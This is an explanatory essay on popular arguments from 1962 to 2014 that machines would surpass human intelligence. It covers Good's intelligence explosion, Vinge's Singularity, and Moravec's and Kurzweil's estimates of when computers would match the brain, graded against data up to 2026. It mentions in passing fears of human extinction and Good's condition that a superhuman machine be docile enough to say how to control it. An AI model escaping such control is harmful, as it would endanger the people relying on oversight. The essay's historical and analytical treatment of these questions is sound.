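# Early popular arguments about machines that surpass human intelligence

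## The writers, their texts and who read whom

From the early 1960s to 2014, a handful of scientists, inventors and journalists told general readers that machines would one day be more intelligent than people, and tried to work out what would follow. The best known are the statistician I. J. Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the computer engineer Bill Joy and the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. They agreed on little except that such machines would come. Kurzweil looked forward to near immortality, and Moravec expected humanity to have a comfortable retirement before it faded away. Joy and Barrat feared extinction. Good was hopeful at first but gloomy some thirty years later.

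Most of this writing appeared in anthologies, magazines and trade books, where people outside computing would come across it. A few technical papers belong with it because the popular writers kept quoting them, especially one by Good. The year 2014 is a reasonable stopping point because Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* that year and gave the subject an academic framework.

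The central idea is superhuman machine intelligence, which means a machine that outperforms the best people at essentially all intellectual work. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. A program that only beats the world chess champion does not qualify, nor does one that does everything about as well as an average office worker. The breadth matters because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and Good's argument for runaway improvement starts from the machine's ability to do it.

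Consciousness is not part of the definition. The philosopher John Searle objected that brains deal in meanings while computers only follow instructions. Gary Chapman, who wrote *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) for the Los Angeles Times, thought this objection devastating, but Moravec (1999) thought it absurd in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*. Searle had imagined a person who holds a conversation by following rules without understanding a word of it, and Moravec replied that the person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent talk. That makes Searle's example impractical, but not clearly wrong. Most of the early arguments don't depend on who is right, since a machine that manipulates symbols without understanding them could still take over a job or a market. The exception is uploading, the copying of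 a person's mind into a computer, because few people would want to live on as an unconscious copy.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight. He thought that most speculation assumed the weak sort, and that the strong sort was the better guide to what was coming.

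### The texts, 1962 to 2014

For much of the Second World War, Good was Alan Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. In 1962 he edited the anthology *The Scientist Speculates* and included his own essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote it for the curious general reader, with jokes ("Oracles of the world unite!") and a forecast of "explosive" progress in science once machines could design better machines. The idea was already some years old. His endnote on "explosive" cites a page in a 1951 statistical journal and a report he wrote for IBM in 1959.

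Good's 1965 paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, an academic series, and grew out of two talks. In a footnote that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*, Good dates the talks to October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles, and January 1963, at a meeting of electrical engineers. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory. According to the table of contents, about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages cover ultraintelligent machines and their value. Those pages made the paper famous, and the public knew them almost entirely through other people's quotations.

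Moravec came to the subject from robot vision, which had persuaded him that the computers of the day were far too weak. In an online preface, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he traces his books to a polemic that the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought in 1978. He was then a student at Stanford's AI laboratory and disagreed with its founder, John McCarthy, who thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. In his reader's report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), McCarthy nevertheless advises Harvard University Press to publish the book, and predicts that readers will find only some of its ideas convincing.

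Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) was soon translated into German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and Italian. In the *Washington Post*, Perrin (1988), in *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, called it probably the most lurid book Harvard's press had ever published and found the prose too technical for the lay audience Moravec was plainly trying to reach. In the *New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, found the prose lucid but complained that Moravec had passed over the question of whether a machine can duplicate a mind at all. The physicist Roger Penrose, who doubted that it can, reviewed the book for the *New York Review of Books* in *Matter Over Mind* (1990). Within about sixteen months of publication, the book had been reviewed in three of the main places where educated Americans read about books.

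Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its lasting name, the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He presented the full essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored, and *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers, printed a slightly changed version that winter. He quoted Good's definition and the runaway passage at length, adding that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. From Moravec's *Mind Children* he took the steady trend in hardware and an estimate of how far computers were from matching the brain. Moravec's website for his next book in turn carried an edited copy of Vinge's essay under the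 title *Technological Singularity*. By 1995, Vinge was explaining the idea in an interview with *Wired*, which Elon University records in a collection of old predictions.

The next two books, Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (Oxford University Press) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Viking), reached reviewers around the turn of 1998 to 1999, so some citations give 1998 and others 1999. Kurzweil was known for inventing a reading machine for the blind. Casti (1999) reviewed the books together for *Nature* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*. He recommended both and found that they told "much the same tale", Kurzweil through direct links between brains and machines and Moravec through the evolution of robots. In March 1999 Indiana University held a symposium on the question, subtitled "The End of Humanity?", and more than 300 people came, according to the Los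 Angeles Times. The organiser, Rob Kling, was unimpressed with the books. He asked where these machines were supposed to come from, since the companies that build machines wanted robot arms for narrow jobs.

Joy read both books, and his essay partly describes reading them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls sitting with Searle in a hotel bar during a technology conference in the autumn of 1998 when Kurzweil came over and continued an argument about whether people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy then found *Robot*, and went back to *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, which he had remembered as cheerful. The essay ran in *Wired* in April 2000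 and widened the subject from intelligent machines to any technology that can copy itself. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers were unlikely to think he was hostile to computers.

Joy's essay mentions neither Good nor Vinge. Joy got his alarm from Moravec and Kurzweil, who reasoned from the growth of computing power. He feared machines that make copies of themselves, and Good's idea of machines that make better versions of themselves plays almost no part in the essay. The later writers in this group had therefore not necessarily read all the earlier ones.

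Kurzweil combined these ideas in *The Singularity Is Near* (Viking, 2005, 672 pages), whose title uses Vinge's word. His *Acknowledgments* thank Moravec in connection with artificial intelligence and robotics, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick in connection with the Singularity. Kurzweil's website also republishes Vinge's 1993 essay. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in his review *The Singularity is Near*, credited Kurzweil with uniting ideas that had been circulating for decades. He compared the book with Paul Ehrlich's *Population Bomb*, as a work that both supporters and critics would have to start from.

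Barrat's interest began when he interviewed Kurzweil in 2000, as Berke reports in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom for an American military journal. His views ended up far from Kurzweil's. For *Our Final Invention* (2013) he travelled to Virginia, where Good had spent his last decades, and talked to Good's friends. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter that appeared online, describes a biographical note he found there, which Good had written in 1998 for an award ceremony but which nobody read aloud. Good's 1965 paper had opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the note he suspected that "survival" should now be replaced by "extinction". In 1962 he had looked forward to the machines as a *deus ex machina*, the god who resolves everything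 at the end of a play. He used the phrase again in 1998, adding that people would probably build this god in their own image.

Barrat also relied on the circle around the Singularity Institute in California, a nonprofit that studied the risks of superhuman machines and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its people had also read Good and Vinge. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* opens with Good's definition, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who set out the group's case for academic readers, begin their chapter with a line from Vinge. Good's most quoted sentence calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge quoted that condition, but the FAQ omits it. By the time Barrat wrote, the condition was the part he cared about, so he restored it and put it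 in italics.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed a year later. According to Berke, it gave optimists and pessimists a shared vocabulary, so they could at least argue about the same questions.

### The Singularity and four roads to it

Vinge's Singularity is the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and our existing models of the future stop working. The definition combines two claims, that something smarter than people now drives progress and that people before that point cannot foresee what lies beyond it. In *Omni* he compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole. He had noticed the limit on foresight in his own writing, where he found that science fiction writers could no longer set a believable story a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between slowed progress.

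The word "singularity" had appeared earlier, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge quoted the passage but thought that von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. He seems to have come across the precedent late. In a 2001 interview that the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes in its entry *Singularity*, he recalls first using the term on a panel in 1982, and mentions von Neumann only when discussing his search for precursors for the NASA talk.

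Popular usage soon drifted back towards von Neumann's meaning. The dictionary has a 1989 example in which the Singularity is just the time when change comes too fast to keep up with. The difference in meaning matters when people argue over whether the Singularity is near, because fast change is far easier to find than a superhuman mind.

Vinge listed four ways of getting there:

- **Artificial intelligence.** Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
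- **Networks.** A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- **Interfaces.** The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- **Biology.** Scientists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for the routes to superhuman intelligence that run through computer networks and human-computer interfaces. He thought they were very probably easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He thought a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. He wrote that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but by the end he doubted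 it, because amplified individuals would make a sinister elite and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

Vinge took the existence of four routes as a further reason for confidence that the event would happen. They are weaker support than they seem, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better hardware and would all suffer if hardware stalled. Only the biological route does not depend on it in this way. Good had also treated biology as the fallback in 1962, when he wrote that if machines reached a limit, the main hope of an explosion in science would lie in specially bred human geniuses.

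### Which argument rests on which

A writer has to show that machines can reach human-level intelligence, and roughly when, before it is worth asking how quickly they would surpass it. The speed matters because governments and labour markets would have time to adjust if machines took thirty years to go from competent to superhuman, but not if they took a month. The effects on jobs, incomes and human survival depend a good deal on both answers. Control comes next, since only a capable machine needs restraining, and the case for stopping development altogether rests on the fear that restraint will fail. Vinge's essay follows nearly this order, but he discusses confinement before asking how bad things could get.

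Some of the consequences depend on much less than the full chain of argument. Vinge expected the automation of higher and higher-level jobs to be a symptom of the approaching Singularity. In 1962, Good expected "low-grade robots" to cause unemployment, though cleverer machines might design them. Refuting the intelligence explosion therefore does not refute the worry about wages, and much the same is true of the worry that people will gradually hand over decisions.

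Later writers also tried to rely less on the first step of the argument. The Singularity Institute said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem which faster chips would not solve. In Berke's summary, Barrat argued that any probability above zero is enough to take the risk seriously when the existence of humanity is at stake. This argument does not fail if a predicted date passes, but the lower the probability, the more it depends on the size of the stake. Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, based their case on the growth of computing power, so a reader who doubted their projections, or their estimate of the brain's computing power, had little reason to accept the rest.

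## When computers would match the brain

Nobody in the 1980s or 1990s knew how to program a machine to think as well as a person, so the writers who predicted when machines would do so relied mostly on hardware. They estimated how much computing a brain does, plotted how fast computers were getting cheaper, and looked for the year of hardware parity, when a computer could do as many useful operations per second as a human brain does by the best available estimate. A fast computer without suitable software is not intelligent, so parity is at most a precondition for a thinking machine. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence before parity. Moravec calculated the date of parity in the most detail.

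### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Physiologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs, his own speciality, do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina gets through about ten such images per second.
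- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second comes to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

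The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec admitted that the retina is not typical, and thought the error could go either way. His figure would be too high if evolution packed the retina unusually densely because it has to be thin and transparent, and too low if the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, has better designs.

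Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a whole brain in two ways. The first used IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check is weak. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this agrees with the estimate, though the byte per synapse was also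 a rough guess.

The calculation allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. That is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, as Moravec conceded in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). He was estimating the computing power needed by efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. Copying a particular person's brain cell by cell, which uploading might require, could take much more.

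His estimate had also grown over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. The last tenfold increase came entirely from choosing between two reasonable ways of scaling up, which suggests how uncertain the estimate is.

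In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million one-chip computers and match the brain in about ten years. No such project followed. By the mid-1980s he was predicting that a $10,000 computer would have enough power by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s that a $1,000 computer would by about 2030. The later forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but he could keep roughly the same date because computers had begun to get cheaper faster.

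### From an estimate to a year

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain's computing power within about a decade. He didn't expect anyone to use one to make a single artificial person, because the machines cost tens of millions of dollars and millions of real people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

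To work out when computers would match the brain, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, collected the prices and speeds of calculating machines since 1900. He found that computing power at a given price had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s, and again in 1996, that chips were near their limits. Moravec pointed out that the industry had got past the first set of limits and that progress had sped up.

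The last machine in Moravec's data is a 1997 Gateway personal computer, which offered 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price would take an 840,000-fold improvement, or just under twenty doublings. Computers would match the brain in 2017 if power doubled every year, around 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's answer, the 2020s, therefore allowed for a somewhat slower pace than he saw at the time. Joy's date rests on nearly the same calculation. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which is twenty doublings at 18 months each.

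Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate of the brain changes the date fairly little. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, so if the brain does a thousand times more computing than Moravec thought, computers would match it ten years later if their power doubles every year, or twenty years later if it doubles every two years. Doubts about the retina comparison could therefore justify moving the forecast from the 2020s to the 2030s or 2040s, but not dismissing it. The doubling time matters just as much, since changing it from one year to two delays parity by about twenty years even if the estimate of the brain is exactly right.

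Vinge considered a much larger error. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 66 years at the same rates, so computers would match the brain between 2026 and 2059.

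Vinge was gloomier and thought that in this case the Singularity might never happen. Hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s, he expected, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. This claim about chip design might have been true, but the size of the gap doesn't establish it.

### The dates they gave

In 1962 Good guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", which was the earliest date anyone offered and the least seriously meant. He reasoned partly from the cortex, which he estimated had some ten billion neurons, each with a hundred dendrites (input branches). He suspected he had overestimated the cost, since electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would then cost many times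 more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. He also allowed that machines might never get beyond being very useful for looking things up, translating and writing uninspired poetry, though he did not expect this. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years so that his prediction couldn't keep moving into the future, because the writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for spending the previous thirty years promising results in thirty years.

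Moravec went further and described the machines along the way. In Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, four generations of general-purpose robots follow one another at ten-year intervals, in loose imitation of the evolution of animals:

| Generation | Years | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Seeing, handling objects and moving about |
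| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot that failed at some step in a cramped kitchen would need new software from its supplier. A second-generation robot would find its own way of doing the job by trial and error, while a third-generation one would make its mistakes in simulation and probably succeed at the first real attempt. The fourth generation would accept instructions as general as "earn a living". The figures aren't quite consistent, since the same article puts the brain at ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS, more than three times its figure for the human-class robot.

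Kurzweil gave separate dates for when hardware would match the brain and when software would reach human-level intelligence. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a $1,000 machine would have the computing power of a brain by 2019, and that machines would reach human-level intelligence in 2029. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) puts the hardware date "around 2020", with the software following by 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, estimates the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and still has computers matching the brain around 2023. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the Singularity comes later, in about 2045.

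| Writer | Expected event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | A brain's computing power for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots that reason like people | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec, 1998 | A brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2020s |
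| Kurzweil, 1999 | A brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2029 |
| Joy, 2000 | Cheap computers powerful enough for human-level machines | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | About 2045 |

The dates predicted from the 1990s onwards cluster around 2020 to 2040, but the forecasts were mostly not independent. Vinge cited Moravec, and Joy took his expectations from Moravec and Kurzweil, who were both extending much the same price curve.

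### Do neurons compute more than Moravec assumed?

Several readers' comments accompany Moravec's 1998 essay, with his replies. In one, Anders Sandberg, who thought the retina too specialised to represent the whole brain, based an estimate on the cortex instead. He divided it into about 10⁸ columns of cells with 10¹⁴ links between them, assumed about 100 signals per second on each link, and counted one instruction per signal. That gives 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals measures how much activity the brain produces, whereas a computer needs to match only the end result.

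Paul Hughes objected that neurons are not simple on-off switches, and that the tiny protein tubes inside them, called microtubules, might also process information. If so, he thought, Moravec's estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Another commenter, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and noted that all cells with a nucleus have them. Moravec replied that his method starts from what a whole retina accomplishes, so it already includes the contribution of every mechanism inside the cells, known or unknown, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

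Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith notes that the retina can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats these numbers as weak evidence, because they depend on details such as image size and because the networks may use more computation than they need.

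Carlsmith puts more weight on a count of signals between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on his preferred estimates each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses per second. Allowing up to 100 operations for each signal, he gets a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Moravec's total therefore holds up better than his account of the retina. It is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, and a tenfold error would delay the date when computers match the brain by three to seven years.

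### Would the software be ready?

Moravec argued that AI improves at about the pace at which AI researchers get faster machines. His main evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because funding shrank and more researchers shared it. When their machines began to speed up after 1990, programs started to read print, take dictation and steer vehicles across the country. His old adviser McCarthy, who joked that AI lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins, blamed the programs instead of the machines.

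The economist Robin Hanson raised the best objection among the 1998 comments. He argued that the examples that tracked computing power (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on speed. Those researchers had chosen problems limited by a lack of knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to think that faster chips would supply it. Hanson also asked whether, if speed was what mattered, AI would advance faster with most of its researchers fired and the money spent on supercomputers for the rest.

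Moravec built a small model to examine the question. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations achieve full AI in year 20, when the workstations become fast enough. Dismissing half of the researchers and doubling the computing for the rest moves the date to year 19. With only ten researchers, each with a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because discoveries depend partly on luck and so few people would have fewer chances to make them. This concedes much of Hanson's point, since it means that hardware sets the pace only while enough people are experimenting with it.

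Duch made the objection more bluntly. A large project to build "fifth generation" computers had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and little had come of it. Speed was necessary, he wrote, but so was the right structure. Moravec fell back on evolution, which had produced human intelligence by trial and error, through small steps that were each useful in themselves. If blind search could do it, he argued, engineers could too, especially since they can study the human brain. This is a decent reason to think the software is possible, but it barely helps in estimating whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

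Vinge thought the software would be tricky and involve many false starts, so he expected intelligent machines only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil similarly allowed ten years between the hardware and the software. In Carlsmith's modern version of the objection, a computer able to run a system may be far too weak to train it. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games in training, for example. But training also turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. This supports Moravec against Hanson, because much of the missing knowledge can come from computing. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he imagined large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, learning from big training sets and passing on the results for copying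 into thousands of cheaper machines.

### Searle and Penrose

Software delays and complicated neurons would only postpone the date, but Searle and Penrose denied that a computer could have a mind at all. Vinge gave their arguments equal weight as reasons the Singularity might not happen, though one would undermine the forecasts much more than the other.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Searle's Chinese Room argument among five famous predictions about AI, but the argument contains almost no prediction about dates. It describes a rule-follower who gives perfectly good answers without understanding them, so it sets no limit on what a machine can do.

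If correct, Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) would limit what machines could do. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their insight can't come from following rules, and he looked for its source in undiscovered physics. The usual reply is that a mathematician sees the truth of the statement only by assuming that the rules are consistent, and a machine can make that assumption too. Even if Penrose is right about these statements, they rarely come up in ordinary mathematics. In 1996, as Moravec noted, a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and by the end of 2026 AI models were proving major theorems. Such proofs don't refute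 Penrose, but they show that his argument implies very little about what machines can do in practice.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Good's predicted dates were wrong by a wide margin. Vinge's range has four years left, and Kurzweil's date for human-level intelligence is three years away. *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024) quotes an email in which Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 an AI will be able to do any cognitive task an educated person can, though he adds that matching the best poets may take longer.

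Moravec's hardware forecast was close. By the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, according to *Chip performance per dollar* by the research group Epoch AI. A bit-operation count multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, just under the 10¹⁴ in his forecast. The comparison favours Moravec a little, because Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets and counts only the chip, not the rest of the computer. The chips are also specialised for simple arithmetic in bulk, whereas Moravec had assumed a general-purpose computer. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on the 1998 essay, had questioned that assumption. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage might be short-lived.

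Kurzweil was wrong to expect growth in computing power per dollar to keep speeding up. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, doubled every 2.46 years. For AI chips sold since 2023, the doubling time is 1.7 years. Both rates are much slower than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s. The slower growth matters more for Kurzweil's larger estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought roughly a hundredth of that. At the recent rate, it would buy the full amount in about 2037, about fourteen years later than he predicted.

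Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030, but graphics cards have recently become more expensive. The lowest price for Nvidia's RTX 5080, whose speed is in the right range, rose from $990 in November 2025 to $1,268 by early 2026, according to PC Gamer's *The latest graphics cards are all increasing in price* (2026). Card prices across ten countries then rose 35% in the three months to the end of October, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). AI data centres are buying up the memory chips, and Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) quotes the chairman of the memory maker SK Hynix as expecting shortages until at least 2030. A few years of rising prices could delay parity for home computers beyond Moravec's deadline, even though data centres have already reached parity.

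Moravec's $1,000 condition has proved less accurate than his arithmetic. He thought nobody would spend supercomputer money on AI. When a commenter named David Villa suggested that it might be worth spending $20 million just to prove human-level AI possible, Moravec replied that too few people saw the need. According to Epoch AI, sales of AI chips were about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Moravec was mistaken to compare the cost of an expensive computer with that of one cheap human being because, as he himself remarked, a trained program can be copied, which spreads the cost of making it over all its users.

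Kurzweil is the only one of these writers whose predictions other people have graded in bulk, because he made so many. He credited himself with 102 right out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares outside scores of his predictions for 2009 and concludes that he can claim at most 50% accuracy; the harshest assessors marked 30% true and 57% false. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his 1999 statements about 2019 and judged about half of them plainly false. The five that every volunteer marked false all concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote presence. These results are still better than guessing would give, since most of the statements were quite specific. But they are poor evidence about 2029, because the statements mostly concern whether people would adopt particular gadgets by a particular year.

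Moravec's robots provide a more direct test of his theory. At the end of 2025, the money that bought 10¹⁴ operations per second bought nearly ninety times the computing power he had specified for the third generation, and about thirty times what he had specified for the fourth. By his timetable, robots that learn on the job should have been common by 2020, and the robots of the 2020s should be rehearsing unfamiliar chores in simulation. General-purpose household robots still lag far behind that, even though AI models prove theorems, so computing power can't be the only thing that determines the pace of progress.

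Moravec's sequence of robot generations starts with perception and movement and ends with reasoning, but development has happened in the reverse order. He had better reasons than most to expect this, because he argued in the 1993 article that reasoning is much easier for machines than seeing and acting. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting seeing and acting and perhaps a hundred thousand years on reasoning. He put reasoning last because he thought a robot would need a good working model of its surroundings before it had anything to reason about. He also expected a separate AI industry to perfect reasoning programs in the meantime.

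In 1998 Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This comparison has held up much better than his timetable for robots, but conversation is a large exception. It belongs on the peaks with social interaction, yet machines learned it well before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. Moravec had expected robots to understand language by connecting words to a simulated physical world, whereas language models learned most of it from text.

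## Machines that design better machines

Hardware parity concerns machines that equal people. Good cared more about what would happen next, because he expected a machine somewhat better than the best people to lead quickly to enormously better ones. He called this the intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument

Good's case for the explosion fits into one paragraph of the 1965 paper. It has four steps:

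1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, so an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step is fairly convincing for the first redesign. If the machine is the best that people could build, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But Good gave no reason in the paragraph to expect later improvements to be as easy as the first, so his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong.

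The third step is weaker than it looks, because the definition compares the machine with individuals, but thousands of engineers work together to design a modern computer. A machine that far outdid the best of them might still not outdo the whole group. Good partly answered this in his 1962 essay, where he expected the machines to communicate so closely that they would act as one, whereas human committees have to rely on speech. Copying also supports the step, since the owner of one machine that designs well could run thousands of copies.

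Good also thought that the step from ordinary to superhuman ability would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but in a passage that Barrat quotes, he thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. If he was right, the intelligence explosion would begin soon after machines matched ordinary human ability, but if exceptional ability costs a thousand times as much as ordinary ability, the wait could be long.

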